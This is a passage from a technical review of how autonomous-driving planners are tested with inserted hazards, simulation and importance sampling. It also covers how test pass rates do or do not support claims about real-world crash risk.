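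Since the recording contains no correct response to an added hazard, Luo and colleagues compare the planner's predicted path with the hazard region instead. For each edited scene, u is 1 if the ego vehicle's body would touch the region anywhere along the path and 0 otherwise. The shortest distance between the two is d, and d_safe is the clearance that the task requires. The metrics are averages over all scenes:

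- Unsafe Rate (UR) = average of u
- Hazard Clearance Compliance (HCC) = average of (1 − u) × min(d / d_safe, 1)
- Hazard Proximity Response (HPR) = average of (1 − u) × d_safe / (|d − d_safe| + d_safe)
- Counterfactual Trajectory Shift (CTS) = average of √[(xₑ − xₒ)² + (yₑ − yₒ)²], taken over all points on the path

In the last formula, (xₑ, yₑ) is a point on the path predicted from the edited images, and (xₒ, yₒ) is the point for the same moment on the path predicted from the original images.

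If the required clearance is one metre, a path that passes half a metre from the hazard scores 0.5 on HCC and 0.67 on HPR. A path three metres away scores 1 on HCC but 0.33 on HPR, because HPR falls when the planner leaves more room than required. Luo and colleagues therefore judge safety by UR and HCC.

#### Results for seven planners

The last column is HCC divided by the share of paths that stayed out of the region. This is the average share of the required clearance that those paths kept.

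| Planner | UR | HCC | HPR | CTS | Clearance kept by paths outside the region |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ST-P3 | 78.11% | 21.03% | 18.59% | 1.57 m | 96% |
| Impromptu VLA | 78.92% | 19.64% | 18.87% | 2.20 m | 93% |
| LightEMMA | 79.51% | 18.66% | 18.04% | 1.68 m | 91% |
| VAD | 80.26% | 13.89% | 13.47% | 1.68 m | 70% |
| AutoVLA | 81.93% | 10.37% | 11.26% | 1.97 m | 57% |
| OmniDrive | 83.36% | 9.52% | 9.84% | 1.40 m | 57% |
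| DrivoR | 92.13% | 4.86% | 5.42% | 1.25 m | 62% |

Each planner's path entered the hazard region in at least 78% of scenes. ST-P3 and OmniDrive differ by only five points in UR, but ST-P3's HCC is more than twice OmniDrive's because ST-P3's safe paths usually left enough room.

The test is open loop, so these figures are not crash rates. Luo and colleagues claim only that it measures local hazard compliance, not closed-loop safety or whether the whole route is valid. The region is fixed, so a path counts as unsafe even if it would cross the region after a pedestrian had left. The stated screening rules cover road layout, available space and hidden areas, but not whether the ego vehicle could stop in time.

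The main results give UR only for the edited scenes. If a planner's original paths would have crossed the hazard regions in 82% of scenes, a UR of 80% would mean that it hardly responded. If the original figure were 100%, the same UR would mean that it avoided a fifth of the hazards. CTS shows that the edits changed the predictions, mostly along the direction of travel, but it does not show whether the planner slowed down or sped up.

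### An inserted pedestrian and the RAP planner

A student project at Carnegie Mellon University looked more closely at one planner, RAP, which turns camera images directly into a planned path. The students added jaywalking pedestrians to front-camera images, with 144 scenes at each speed tested, and counted a response as correct if the planned path stopped short of the pedestrian. This test was also open loop, and the results come from a project page, not a reviewed paper.

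At 3.0 m/s, RAP stopped correctly in 48.61% of scenes, although the students report that stopping was physically possible in all of them. At 7.5 m/s, it stopped in 11 of 144 scenes (7.64%). At 13.1 m/s, it almost never stopped.

RAP also receives the car's current acceleration as an input. When the students set that input to −2 m/s² at the lowest speed, correct stops rose to 96.53%. They conclude that RAP perceives the pedestrian but has not learned to brake hard from images. They found no deceleration above 4.84 m/s² in 103,173 training scenes.

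The experiment does not establish that conclusion. The input acceleration of −2 m/s² means that the car is already braking. At that rate, it would stop from 3.0 m/s within 2.25 metres whether or not anyone is ahead. RAP may simply have continued the deceleration, as networks did in the ChauffeurNet research. Running RAP with the same input on the unedited images would show whether it also stops without the added hazard. A lack of hard braking in the training data is also a weak explanation at 3.0 m/s, because gentle braking at 3 m/s² stops the car in 1.5 metres.

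RAP responded correctly to groups of pedestrians in 29.5% of scenes and to single pedestrians in 12.8%. A larger group is easier to see, so this result doesn't rule out that RAP failed to detect some of the pedestrians.

### Closed-loop tests in reconstructed scenes

In *NeuroNCAP*, Ljungbergh, Tonderski and colleagues (2024) had two camera-based planners, UniAD and VAD, drive through NeRF reconstructions of 14 nuScenes sequences. The researchers added a vehicle that the ego vehicle would hit after about four seconds unless the planner braked or steered. The added vehicle stood in the lane, approached head-on or crossed from the side. They ran each scenario 100 times with small random changes.

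Both planners also output the objects they detect. The researchers used these detections to build a simple baseline that brakes for anything less than two seconds ahead and within two metres to either side. They also tested the planners with a correction step that pushes the planned path away from predicted objects.

| Driver | Collisions, stationary vehicle | Collisions, oncoming vehicle | Collisions, crossing vehicle |
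|---|---|---|---|
| UniAD, no correction | 87.8% | 98.4% | 79.6% |
| VAD, no correction | 96.2% | 99.6% | 81.6% |
| UniAD, with correction | 34.8% | 92.4% | 78.8% |
| VAD, with correction | 28.7% | 73.6% | 49.8% |
| Braking rule with UniAD's detections | 9.6% | 100% | 100% |
| Braking rule with VAD's detections | 6.0% | 100% | 100% |

The stationary scenes give strong evidence of a planning failure. The simple rule, using the planners' own detections, avoided more than 90% of those collisions, so the planners had detected the car in time but did not act on it. The rule gives little evidence about the crashes with oncoming vehicles, because braking alone could not prevent them.

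These results are for planners from 2023. *CriticalScenes* (Theocharous, Caesar and Zhang, 2026) used the same benchmark to test whether training on inserted hazards helps. It mixed 100 hazard scenes, built with Gaussian splatting and each with a safe path to copy, with 100 ordinary recordings. SparseDrive's collision rate fell from 52.7% to 28.2%, while UniAD's fell only from 66.7% to 65.2%. SparseDrive's improvement may be somewhat overstated, because *CriticalScenes* used the training stage with the best closed-loop performance, apparently on this benchmark.

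The same experiment shows that an open-loop score can be a poor predictor of closed-loop collisions. On held-out hazard scenes, UniAD's average distance from the safe path at three seconds fell from 16.77 to 1.99 metres, but its closed-loop collision rate fell by only 1.5 points. SparseDrive's distance rose from 1.97 to 2.39 metres, yet its collision rate almost halved.

HUGSIM, a simulator based on Gaussian splatting, also supports closed-loop tests with inserted vehicles. Lin, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Model-Based Policy Adaptation for Closed-Loop End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, ran ten such scenes. Their adaptation of UniAD raised its route completion from 11.4% to 95.1% and its overall score from 4.5 to 70.4. The no-collision score rose only from 76.2 to 76.8, so the higher overall score does not mean that collisions became much rarer. HUGSIM also registers some false collisions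 because its vehicle boxes do not match the vehicles' true size.

### Cut-ins in generated video

In the 2026 conference paper *Challenger*, Xu, Li and colleagues generate six-camera video of aggressive driving. Their program picks a background vehicle, proposes realistic paths for it, simulates its motion and favours paths that come close to the ego vehicle without touching it. The resulting 156 scenes include cut-ins, tailgating and lane blocking.

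*Composing Driving Worlds through Disentangled Control for Adversarial Scenario Generation* (Zhan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes CompoSIA, a video generator that separately controls the position of road users, their appearance and the ego vehicle's motion. An object's appearance can drift in difficult lighting, such as in a tunnel, so the researchers give the generator a reference image of the object.

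Both groups also generated video of the unedited scenes. The table gives the average share of predicted paths that collide within one, two and three seconds. All the tests were open loop.

| Planner | Recorded video | Generated video, no hazard added | Generated video with altered traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| UniAD (Challenger) | 0.29% | 0.32% | 3.95% |
| VAD (Challenger) | 0.26% | 0.37% | 7.05% |
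| SparseDrive (Challenger) | 0.11% | 0.16% | 1.03% |
| DiffusionDrive (Challenger) | 0.10% | 0.16% | 1.67% |
| Epona (CompoSIA) | 0.35% | 0.59% | 2.89% |

Replacing the recorded video with generated video raised Epona's collision rate by two thirds, even with the traffic unchanged. Altering the traffic then multiplied that rate by five. Comparing the altered video with the recorded video gives a factor of eight, but that includes the effect of generating the video. The other planners' rates rose by factors of about 7 to 19 between the unedited generated video and the altered version, so image quality alone is unlikely to explain those increases.

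Xu and colleagues discard any scene in which the ego vehicle's recorded path would no longer be safe. Each remaining scene therefore has at least one safe path, but a planner could pass by repeating the recorded drive without reacting to the cut-in. Some of the added collisions may also reflect ordinary imprecision, because the altered traffic leaves less room for error. A path that is a metre off may be harmless on an open road but cause a collision beside another car.

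### Testing whether the image caused the failure

Poor image quality is the main alternative explanation for a crash in an edited scene. A planner may miss an inserted car because the renderer drew it badly. It may also brake for a smear or a misplaced shadow and pass a test that it would have failed with a real car. *RECAST* (2026) reports that the same planner had different closed-loop outcomes when only the rendering of the other vehicles changed.

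One control is to render the scene again without a hazard. The two video studies did this, as did Ljungbergh and colleagues for their NeRF scenes. UniAD's error at three seconds rose from 1.16 to 1.24 metres and VAD's from 1.01 to 1.16 metres, which are small changes compared with their collision rates. Lin, Zhang and colleagues also found similar errors on real and re-rendered images for three planners. In *Pseudo-Simulation for Autonomous Driving* (2025), planning scores fell more than perception scores when the viewpoint changed. The researchers attribute this mainly to unfamiliar situations, not rendering errors.

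Re-rendering the original scene does not test the inserted object and usually covers only the recorded viewpoints. To test part of what this misses, the evaluator can use the same software to add a similar car where the planner doesn't need to respond, such as well off the road. If the planned path shifts as much as it does for a car in the lane, the planner is probably reacting to the edit rather than to a hazard.

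The Carnegie Mellon students ran a control of this kind for traffic signs. RAP's response to stop signs, school-zone signs and speed limits was close to zero and no different from its response to an object that was not a traffic sign. They report no such control for the pedestrians. CompoSIA's appearance edits are close to a harmless insertion, because they change how an object looks but not where it is. They raised Epona's collision rate from 0.59% to 0.75%, compared with 2.89% when the traffic was altered. ExceptionDrive's main results include no harmless edit, so they cannot show how much of the path shift was a response to the hazard.

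*Perceives but Doesn't Brake* (2026) froze or moved reconstructed vehicles in front of a driving model, and the model's failure to brake persisted in closed-loop replay. To check for random variation, the study also compared matched replays with no difference in conditions, and found no comparable change in behaviour.

| Study | Unedited scene rendered again | Harmless or appearance-only edit | Planner's detection of the inserted object |
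|---|---|---|---|
| Ljungbergh and colleagues | Yes | None reported | Yes |
| Theocharous and colleagues | None reported | None reported | Yes |
| Xu and colleagues | Yes | None reported | None reported |
| Zhan and colleagues | Yes | Appearance only | None reported |
| Luo and colleagues | None reported | None reported | None reported |
| Carnegie Mellon University | None reported | Traffic signs only | Indirect, for traffic signs only |

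Checking whether the planner detects the inserted object gives the most direct evidence. In the NeuroNCAP scenes, UniAD detected the stationary car in 98% of cases at 15 to 25 metres, and VAD in 96%. VAD detected crossing vehicles at that distance in only 64% of cases, partly because its detection area extends just 15 metres to each side. Some of its crashes with crossing vehicles may therefore result from detection failures.

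Theocharous and colleagues report that SparseDrive and UniAD each detected more than 95% of visible inserted vehicles between 5 and 35 metres away, but only 71.8% and 65.0%, respectively, of those between 25 and 35 metres. Comparing these rates with those for real cars at the same distances would show how much of the shortfall comes from the rendering.

Theocharous and colleagues also use a detection check to reject scenes in which the inserted vehicle is hard to recognise. That makes sense for training data, but in a safety test, rejecting every scene in which the policy misses the car would remove the failures that image-level testing is meant to find. An evaluator can avoid this by having people or an independent detector approve the images first, then counting the policy's misses as failures.

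## From a pass rate to a claim about crash risk

A developer who reports that a policy passed its hazard tests often wants to support a larger claim, namely that vehicles using the policy will seldom crash. The argument runs as follows:

1. The policy passed these tests.
2. The tests represent the hazard type, so a policy that passes them will usually cope with that hazard on the road.
3. The listed hazard types cover the dangerous situations that the vehicle will meet.
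4. Therefore the vehicle's crash rate will be low.

Each of the three premises can be weaker than it looks. The conclusion also depends on how often each hazard occurs, which none of the premises covers.

### What a run of passes can show

Suppose a policy fails a certain kind of test with probability p, and the tests are independent. It then passes n tests in a row with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on p is the value at which this probability falls to 5%:

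upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

| Number of tests, all passed | Upper bound on the failure probability |
|---|---|
| 5 | 45% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 300 | 1% |

A policy that fails 45% of the time still has a one-in-twenty chance of passing five tests out of five, so five passes give a 95% upper bound of 45% on the failure rate. With no failures in n tests, the bound is close to 3/n once n reaches about 20. Sharaf's cruise controller passed four tests out of five, and the one failure raises the bound to 66%. That bound is valid only if his five hazards were random draws from a single population, which they were not.

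The same arithmetic shows why developers can't rely on road driving alone. Zhao, Lam and colleagues (2016) calculate in *Accelerated Evaluation of Automated Vehicles Safety in Lane Change Scenarios* that American vehicles in 2013 travelled about 530,000 miles per police-reported crash and 99 million miles per fatal crash. To show with 95% confidence that a policy's fatal crash rate is no higher than this, a developer would need to drive roughly 300 million miles without a fatal crash.

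### Why variants of one log are not independent

Suppose an evaluator takes ten logs and makes 30 variants of each by placing a stalled car at different distances. The policy passes all 300 tests, and the formula gives a bound of 1%. But the 30 variants of a log share the same street, traffic and approach speed. If the policy can handle a stalled car on a straight road at 15 m/s, it will probably pass most variants of a log with those conditions. It could fail just as consistently on variants of an eleventh log where the road bends.

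If the 30 results from each log always agree, the evaluator has ten independent tests and the bound is 26%. The correct bound usually lies between 1% and 26%. When there are no failures, every result is the same, so the evaluator can't tell how strongly the variants are linked. The cautious choice is therefore to count each log as one test.

*BranchDrive* (Khanzada, Sridhar and Kwon, 2026) follows this rule. Its dataset, built in the CARLA simulator, contains 13 versions of what happened after each of 606 moments in simulated drives. In one version an expert driver stays in control throughout, and in the other 12 the researchers made the vehicle accelerate, brake or steer for 2.5 seconds. That gives 7,878 trajectories, but the paper reports a sample size of 606. To compute confidence intervals, the researchers repeatedly draw whole groups of 13 at random and recalculate the result. If the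 outcomes in each group always agreed, using the number of trajectories as the sample size would make the intervals about 3.6 times too narrow. Even 606 may somewhat overstate the number of independent samples, since the groups come from only 167 clusters of similar routes.

Ljungbergh and colleagues ran each of their scenarios 100 times in reconstructions of 14 recorded sequences. The repeated runs measure the collision rate in those reconstructions precisely, but the evidence about other streets still comes from 14 places.

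### Using the same tests again

The bound also assumes that the developer tested one finished policy once. Suppose a developer tries 20 versions, each of which fails 14% of the time. Any one version has about a 5% chance of passing 20 independent tests, but if the versions' results are unrelated, the chance that at least one passes every test is almost two in three. A developer who keeps that version and reports only its score has much weaker evidence than the formula's 95% confidence level suggests.

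Besides picking the luckiest version, developers usually look at the failures and change the policy until it passes, as Sharaf did with his five tests. Zhao and colleagues object to fixed test programmes in general for this reason, since a manufacturer can tune a vehicle to the listed tests and give less attention to how it behaves elsewhere.

Khanzada and colleagues are unusually clear about having reused their test data. They used one held-out portion of the data to test how well their models predicted the outcomes of different actions, and then to test a method that ranks the actions. They fixed the ranking method before looking at any ranking results. In their view, using the same data for both tests allows consistent comparisons between models but does not give them several independent test sets.

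The ranking method also narrowly failed a criterion they had set in advance. The actions it chose left other road users an average of 3.3 centimetres less space than the baseline did. They did not relax the criterion after seeing the result. They then developed an additional safety check, tested it only on development data, and said a confirmatory trial would need new routes with different road geometry.

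For hazard tests, the equivalent is a sealed set of logs and hazards that the developer opens only after the policy is final. The test report should also include the number of policy versions the developer has already run on each set.

### Comparing two policies on the same scenes

In the reconstructed fatal crashes, Waymo's software prevented 12 of 16 collisions and the reference driver prevented 10. Because both drivers faced the same 16 conflicts, only the conflicts in which exactly one of them prevented the collision are evidence of which is better at preventing collisions.

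If neither driver is better, each differing case is equally likely to favour either one, like a coin toss. With b cases favouring one driver and c favouring the other, the exact two-sided p-value is

p = 2 × P(at most the smaller of b and c heads in b + c tosses)

with a maximum of 1. A p-value is the probability of a result at least this lopsided if the drivers are equally good. If only two cases differ and both favour the software, the p-value is 2 × 0.25 = 0.5. Two fair coins would agree half the time, so this is no evidence of a real difference. If four cases differ and split three to one, the p-value is 0.625.

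Scanlon and colleagues say that the software had a lower risk of serious injury than the reference driver in every simulated conflict. That can't be literally true of conflicts where both avoided the collision. If it means that the software was never worse, then the two drivers differ in exactly two conflicts and the p-value is 0.5. A p-value below 0.05 would require at least six conflicts with a difference, all favouring the same driver, or about 48 conflicts in total if one in eight produces a difference, as here. The sample is also too small to show that the two drivers are equally good.

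Pairing helps much more with larger samples. In an invented example, policy A fails 30 of 300 scenes and policy B fails 42. Both policies fail 28 of these scenes, A alone fails 2, and B alone fails 14. Treating the results as two separate samples gives a p-value of about 0.13. The paired test gives 0.004, because it uses only the 16 scenes that one policy passed and the other failed. The 300 scenes should each come from a different log. If they don't, the evaluator should compare the policies log by log, as Khanzada and colleagues do with their groups.

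### Whether the tests represent the hazard

A hazard type such as "stalled car" includes easy and difficult encounters, and a policy's failure rate in a test depends on the proportion of each. Suppose that on real roads, 95% of stalled cars come into view more than 100 metres ahead, and 5% come into view between 50 and 60 metres ahead. A policy that stops for all of the distant cars and hits 20% of the near ones fails in 1% of real encounters. In testing, it would fail 20% of the time if the evaluator used only near cars, and never if the evaluator used only distant ones.

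A test set built around the minimum gap, where good and bad policies differ most, contains a much larger share of difficult encounters than real driving does, so although its pass rate is useful for comparing policies, it gives a misleading estimate of how often a policy would fail on the road.

Qian, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Test case sampling optimization for safety validation of automated driving systems*, select test cases from a very large study of ordinary driving with two aims. The cases should match real driving conditions, and they should cover the rare high-risk situations. These aims conflict in a small test set, because a sample of 100 moments that mirrored ordinary driving would probably contain no emergencies.

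### Weighting each hazard by how often it occurs

The expected crash rate is a sum over hazard types:

crash rate = Σₕ eₕ × fₕ

Here eₕ is the exposure, the number of times the vehicle meets hazard h per million miles, and fₕ is the probability that the policy crashes in a given encounter.

An invented example with two hazards shows how the weighting can reverse a ranking:

| | Stalled car | Cut-in | Simple average | Expected crashes per million miles |
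|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exposure per million miles | 1 | 20 | | |
| Policy A fails | 1% | 3% | 2% | 0.01 + 0.60 = 0.61 |
| Policy B fails | 10% | 1% | 5.5% | 0.10 + 0.20 = 0.30 |

Policy A has a better test average than policy B but twice as many expected crashes, because it handles the more common hazard worse. B has the lower crash rate whenever dangerous cut-ins are more than 4.5 times as common as stalled cars.

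Severity can reverse the ranking again. A policy may hit a stalled car at close to full speed, while the closing speed in a cut-in is often low. If a crash into a stalled car counts ten times as much as a cut-in crash, A's total is 0.70 and B's is 1.20. A claim about injuries therefore needs a third factor in each term, the expected harm per crash.

The exposure and the failure probability must also refer to the same events. In about 1.33 million miles of recorded driving around Ann Arbor, Zhao and colleagues found about 174,000 lane changes in which a slower vehicle moved in front of the recording car. That is 131,000 per million miles, and nearly all were harmless. The 20 cut-ins in the invented example must therefore be of a much more dangerous kind. Multiplying policy A's 3% failure rate by all 131,000 lane changes would predict almost 4,000 crashes per million miles.

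Exposure also varies by place. Kusano and colleagues found eight to nine times as many pedestrians in Waymo's San Francisco and central Phoenix service areas as in suburban Chandler. Scenes with more than 20 pedestrians in ten seconds were 50 times as likely in San Francisco. A policy with the same failure probabilities in both places could have quite different crash rates, so researchers should state which area an estimate applies to.

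### Importance sampling

Dangerous encounters are so rare that a simulation of ordinary traffic spends nearly all its time on uneventful driving. Importance sampling solves this by testing dangerous encounters far more often than they occur, then giving each result a weight that corrects for the excess. The estimated crash probability is

estimate = (1/n) × Σᵢ I(xᵢ) × f(xᵢ) / g(xᵢ)

In this formula, xᵢ is the situation in test i, and I(xᵢ) is 1 if the policy crashes and 0 if it doesn't. The situation has probability f(xᵢ) in real traffic and g(xᵢ) under the test procedure. For continuous quantities such as gaps and speeds, f and g are probability densities.

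Suppose that one cut-in in 1,000 leaves a very short gap. A thousand tests drawn from real traffic would contain only about one such cut-in, so the evaluator makes 500 of the 1,000 tests short-gap ones. Each short-gap crash gets a weight of 0.001 / 0.5 = 0.002. If the policy crashes in 100 of the short-gap tests and in none of the others, the estimate is 100 × 0.002 / 1,000, or 2 crashes per 10,000 cut-ins.

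An ordinary cut-in has a weight of 0.999 / 0.5, or about 2, so a single crash among those 500 tests would raise the estimate from 2 to about 22 per 10,000. If the evaluator has oversampled the wrong situations, the estimate can look stable for a long time and then jump. If g is zero for some situation in which the policy would crash, the tests never include it and the estimate is too low. Zhao and colleagues therefore make it a condition of the method that the test procedure can produce every crash that real traffic can produce.

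#### Lane changes and car following

In the lane-change study, Zhao and colleagues described each cut-in by the other car's speed, the gap, and the time to collision as it crossed the lane marking. They fitted probability distributions to the recorded lane changes, then shifted these distributions towards short gaps and short times to collision. They chose the shift with the cross-entropy method, which Chang and colleagues later used to search for attacks. Zhao and colleagues also weighted each result, so they could estimate a rate from the search.

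The ideal test distribution would contain only crashes, in the same proportions as in traffic. A single test would then give the crash probability, but the evaluator would already have to know that probability to construct the distribution. Evaluators can use the cross-entropy method to search for a practical approximation.

*Accelerated Evaluation of Automated Vehicles in Car-Following Maneuvers* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2016) extended the approach to a lead vehicle that changes speed throughout the run. At each step, the simulator draws the lead vehicle's next acceleration from a distribution that depends on its current speed and acceleration. The researchers shift the mean of this distribution towards accelerations likely to cause a crash. The weight for a run is based on the probability of its whole sequence of accelerations, which is the product of the probabilities at each step.

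Both studies continued until the estimate was within 20% of the true value, with 80% confidence. A "conflict" means the vehicles came within about 30 feet of each other.

| Event | Ordinary sampling | Importance sampling | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lane change, conflict | 45,300 miles | 16.4 miles | 2,770 times |
| Lane change, crash | 47.1 million miles | 4,020 miles | 11,700 times |
| Car following, conflict | 1.07 million runs | 3,260 runs | 328 times |
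| Car following, crash | 430 million runs | 3,840 runs | 112,000 times |

The gains are larger for rarer events. However, the lane-change figures include gains from both the sampling method and skipping the miles between lane changes. The conflict estimate needed 364 simulated lane changes instead of 5,900, so the sampling method alone accounts for a factor of about 16.

Making the traffic more erratic is not enough to estimate crash risk. For comparison, the car-following researchers drew the lead vehicle's accelerations uniformly from a wide range. The vehicle's speed went up and down, but crashes remained rare, and a million runs did not give a usable estimate.

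In both studies, the weighted estimate agreed with a much longer simulation of ordinary traffic. This confirms that the weighting works, but both simulations use the same traffic model. If the fitted distribution understates how often drivers cut in with a two-metre gap, both estimates will be wrong by the same amount. The vehicles under test also used simple modelled controllers, and each scene had one other vehicle.

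#### Many vehicles at once

With many vehicles and many time steps, the weight becomes a product of many ratios and can vary enormously between runs. *Intelligent driving intelligence test for autonomous vehicles with naturalistic and adversarial environment* (Feng, Yan and colleagues, 2021) reduces this problem by having the surrounding vehicles behave normally most of the time. A trained program decides when one of them should make a dangerous manoeuvre, and which one. Feng, Yan and colleagues report that this greatly reduces the required test miles without biasing the estimate.

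In *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles*, Feng, Sun and colleagues (2023) trained neural networks to control the vehicles around the one being tested. Most moments in a drive have no bearing on whether a crash follows, and a network that learns from all of them learns slowly, so the researchers used only safety-critical data (Michigan Engineering, 2023). They report that the resulting tests are unbiased and 1,000 to 100,000 times as efficient as ordinary simulation. A test in which surrounding vehicles behave as attackers can therefore still yield a crash rate, provided that the evaluator knows how likely each attack is in the test and in normal traffic.

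A policy may also have several unrelated weaknesses. It might fail both when a car cuts in very close and when a lead vehicle brakes gently for a long time. A test distribution with a single peak can concentrate on one weakness and almost never sample the other. *Test Against High-Dimensional Uncertainties* (2022) describes the usual remedy, which is to combine several distributions, each centred on the most likely version of a different kind of failure.

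### Why a chosen edit has no weight

An expert who places a stalled car 40 metres ahead has not drawn that distance from a probability distribution, so there is no g to put in the formula. There is usually no f either, because nobody has measured how often a stalled car comes into view at that distance, at that speed, on that kind of street. The logs may also not be typical of ordinary driving. The scenes in the Waymo Open Motion Dataset, for example, were found by searching for merges, turns and close passes.

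The same problem is worse in a search for collisions, because a program such as STRIVE adjusts each scene until the planner crashes. STRIVE's traffic model rates how plausible each vehicle's motion is, but the search gives that rating almost no weight for the attacking vehicle.

Even a reliable plausibility score for one scene would not give a crash rate, because the exact gap and speed in that scene will almost never occur again. To estimate a rate, the evaluator needs to know which similar scenes also lead to a crash and how often they occur in real traffic.

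An evaluator who plans from the start can give edited logs usable weights by choosing logs at random from a representative collection, drawing each hazard's distance, speed and timing from a stated distribution, and estimating from road data how often each combination occurs. The last step is the hardest. *Learning naturalistic driving environment with statistical realism* shows what it can involve for one roundabout. Its traffic model produced 1.25 crashes per 10,000 kilometres, compared with 1.21 in reality, and the paper uses police reports from 2016 to 2020 to check the types and severity of the simulated crashes. An evaluator would need comparable data for every kind of road and hazard in the test set.

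### Hazards that nobody listed

The sum includes only the hazard types on the list, so a type missing from the list adds nothing to the estimate, however many crashes it causes.

Kusano and colleagues measured this gap in Waymo's library. They reviewed 419 simulated events from road testing. In each, a test driver had taken over from the software, which would otherwise have had to respond to another road user. The library did not cover 106 of these events, or 25%. In 46 of those, a vehicle left a parking space or driveway in a way that the existing scenarios did not include. Waymo added scenarios to fill the gaps. The researchers regard the result as evidence that the library already covered most such events and that comparing it with road testing is worthwhile.

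Both points are fair, but the team started with a library of thousands of scenarios from an earlier service area. A list of four or five hazards will miss far more than that library did. Adding the 106 events also does not show how much the library still misses. Measuring that would take new events that the team had not used to expand it.

The bound for zero failures also applies to missing hazards. If a hazard never appears in a million miles of recordings, its true rate could still be as high as three per million miles, at 95% confidence. If the policy always crashes when it meets that hazard, the hazard could add as many as three crashes per million miles, ten times policy B's total in the invented example.

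Randomised tests can find some unlisted hazards. In the car-following study, one pattern appeared repeatedly: the lead vehicle sped up, the automated vehicle accelerated to catch up, and the lead vehicle then braked hard. Zhao and colleagues point out that the Euro NCAP and ISO tests of the time did not include this sequence. But their simulation could vary only the lead vehicle's acceleration, so it could not have produced a mattress in the road or a car reversing out of a driveway. In addition to its collision-avoidance tests, Waymo looks for such cases by running new software on many past drives and by analysing hazards systematically.

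### What unweighted tests are good for

Waymo deliberately does not weight the scenarios in its collision-avoidance library by how often they occur. Kusano and colleagues state that the library is meant to check whether the software has the responses it needs in its service area, not to estimate a crash rate. About 48% of the more than 13,000 scenarios involve a pedestrian or cyclist, which reflects what the team wanted to test, not how often these conflicts happen.

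Testing this way is useful for finding defects. If a policy drives into a stalled car 150 metres ahead on a clear road, the developer can find and repair the defect without knowing how many cars break down per million miles.

A fixed test set also catches regressions, cases that an earlier version handled and a new one fails. Methods that adapt the scenarios to each version's weaknesses may find more failures, but Kusano and colleagues note that these methods make versions harder to compare because each one faces different scenes. Exhaustive testing would avoid that problem, but Kusano and colleagues estimate that just covering every possible appearance of the objects could make the test set hundreds or thousands of times larger.

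Weighting can also hide a serious fault. In the invented example, policy B has the lower crash rate even though it hits one stalled car in ten. A developer who looked only at the weighted total might release B without fixing the fault. Waymo guards against this by requiring its software to match the reference driver in every group of scenarios.

An unweighted pass rate can't measure how much a new version reduces crashes on the road. If the new version raises the pass rate from 90% to 95%, it has halved the failures in the test set. But the crash rate may hardly change if the scenes it fixed are rare in traffic, or may fall by much more than half if they are common.

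## Whether simulated results hold on the road

Hazard tests measure the probability of a crash in simulation, which may differ from the probability on a real road. Researchers call the difference between a simulated event and its real counterpart the reality gap.

*The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues, 2026) points out that the gap can mislead in two ways. A simulator that makes driving easier than it is in reality gives false confidence because it hides failures that would happen on the road. For example, a simulated car may avoid a crash by braking harder than any real car could. A simulator that makes driving harder gives false alarms, and engineers waste time on faults that exist only in the simulator. A replayed car running into a braking ego vehicle can be one of these false alarms.

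### Where the gap comes from

Suppose a stalled car stands 50 metres ahead of an ego vehicle travelling at 20 m/s. In simulation, the policy starts to brake after 0.75 seconds, slows at 6 m/s² and stops with 1.7 metres to spare. Small differences on the real road would turn this pass into a crash:

| What is different on the road | Speed at impact |
|---|---|
| The software takes 0.1 s longer to respond | 2 m/s |
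| The brakes take almost half a second to reach full force | 6 m/s |
| The sensors first detect the car at 45 m instead of 50 m | 6 m/s |
| A wet surface limits braking to 4 m/s² | 11 m/s |

Other drivers may also react differently from the simulated ones.

Errors can also cancel out at one speed but not at another, so a comparison at a single speed can miss them. Suppose a simulator assumes a delay of 1.0 second before braking at 6 m/s², while the real car has a delay of 0.75 seconds and brakes at 5.2 m/s². At 20 m/s, the simulated car stops in 53.3 metres and the real car in 53.5 metres. At 30 m/s, the simulated car stops in 105 metres and the real car in 109 metres.

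One way to find the source of an error is to compare one part of the system at a time. *A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) describes a test that sends identical control inputs to a real vehicle and a simulated one, then compares their speeds and paths. Any difference must come from the vehicle model, because the test doesn't involve perception or planning. The same study compares complete drives using the Fréchet distance, which is the length of the shortest leash that would let a person walk along one path and a dog along the other, with neither turning back.

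Lambertenghi and colleagues reviewed 235 studies that measure the gap between simulation and reality or try to reduce it. Of these, 132 compare simulated and real results directly or under matched conditions. Only 61 report more than one kind of measurement, such as both perception accuracy and safety outcomes. In 147 studies, the reference used to check the results omits steering, brakes and vehicle dynamics. These studies cannot show whether a car that stops in simulation would also stop on a road, even if they produce better images or more natural traffic.

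### The same event in simulation and on a track

Fremont, Kim and colleagues (2020), in *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, tested the same event in simulation and on a real test track in California. A car running Apollo, an open-source driving program, turns right at a junction while a pedestrian starts to cross, hesitates and then walks on. The researchers built a detailed virtual copy of the track and varied when the pedestrian set off, how far the pedestrian walked before hesitating, and how long the pedestrian hesitated. A run counted as unsafe if the pedestrian came within 2.5 metres of the car's centre, which is about 40 centimetres from the front bumper.

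About 2% of the 1,294 simulated cases were unsafe. The researchers picked seven cases and ran them 23 times on the real track, with a dummy on a motorised platform as the pedestrian.

| Result in simulation | Cases | Track runs | Unsafe track runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe | 2 | 8 | 5 |
| Safe, but close to unsafe cases | 3 | 10 | 1 |
| Safe by a wide margin | 2 | 5 | 0 |

One of the five unsafe runs in the first row was a collision. Fremont and colleagues report 62.5% agreement for the unsafe cases and 93.3% for the safe ones. Repeated runs of one case are not independent, for the same reason that variants of one log are not, so it is safer to compare cases than runs. Both simulated failures had an unsafe track run, compared with one of the five simulated passes. Chance alone would produce that difference about one time in seven, whereas it would produce the contrast between runs less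 than 1% of the time if all 23 were independent. The experiment suggests that simulation is a useful guide to which tests to stage, but seven cases are too few to establish how often simulation and track results agree.

Individual results could differ widely between simulation and the track. In one case the car passed 5.85 metres from the pedestrian in simulation and 1.94 metres away in one of the track runs. A single track run is not a reliable standard either, since five runs with the same settings in another case gave closest distances from 3.4 to 14.4 metres. The equipment probably caused part of this spread, because a person had to start the dummy by hand when a countdown ended.

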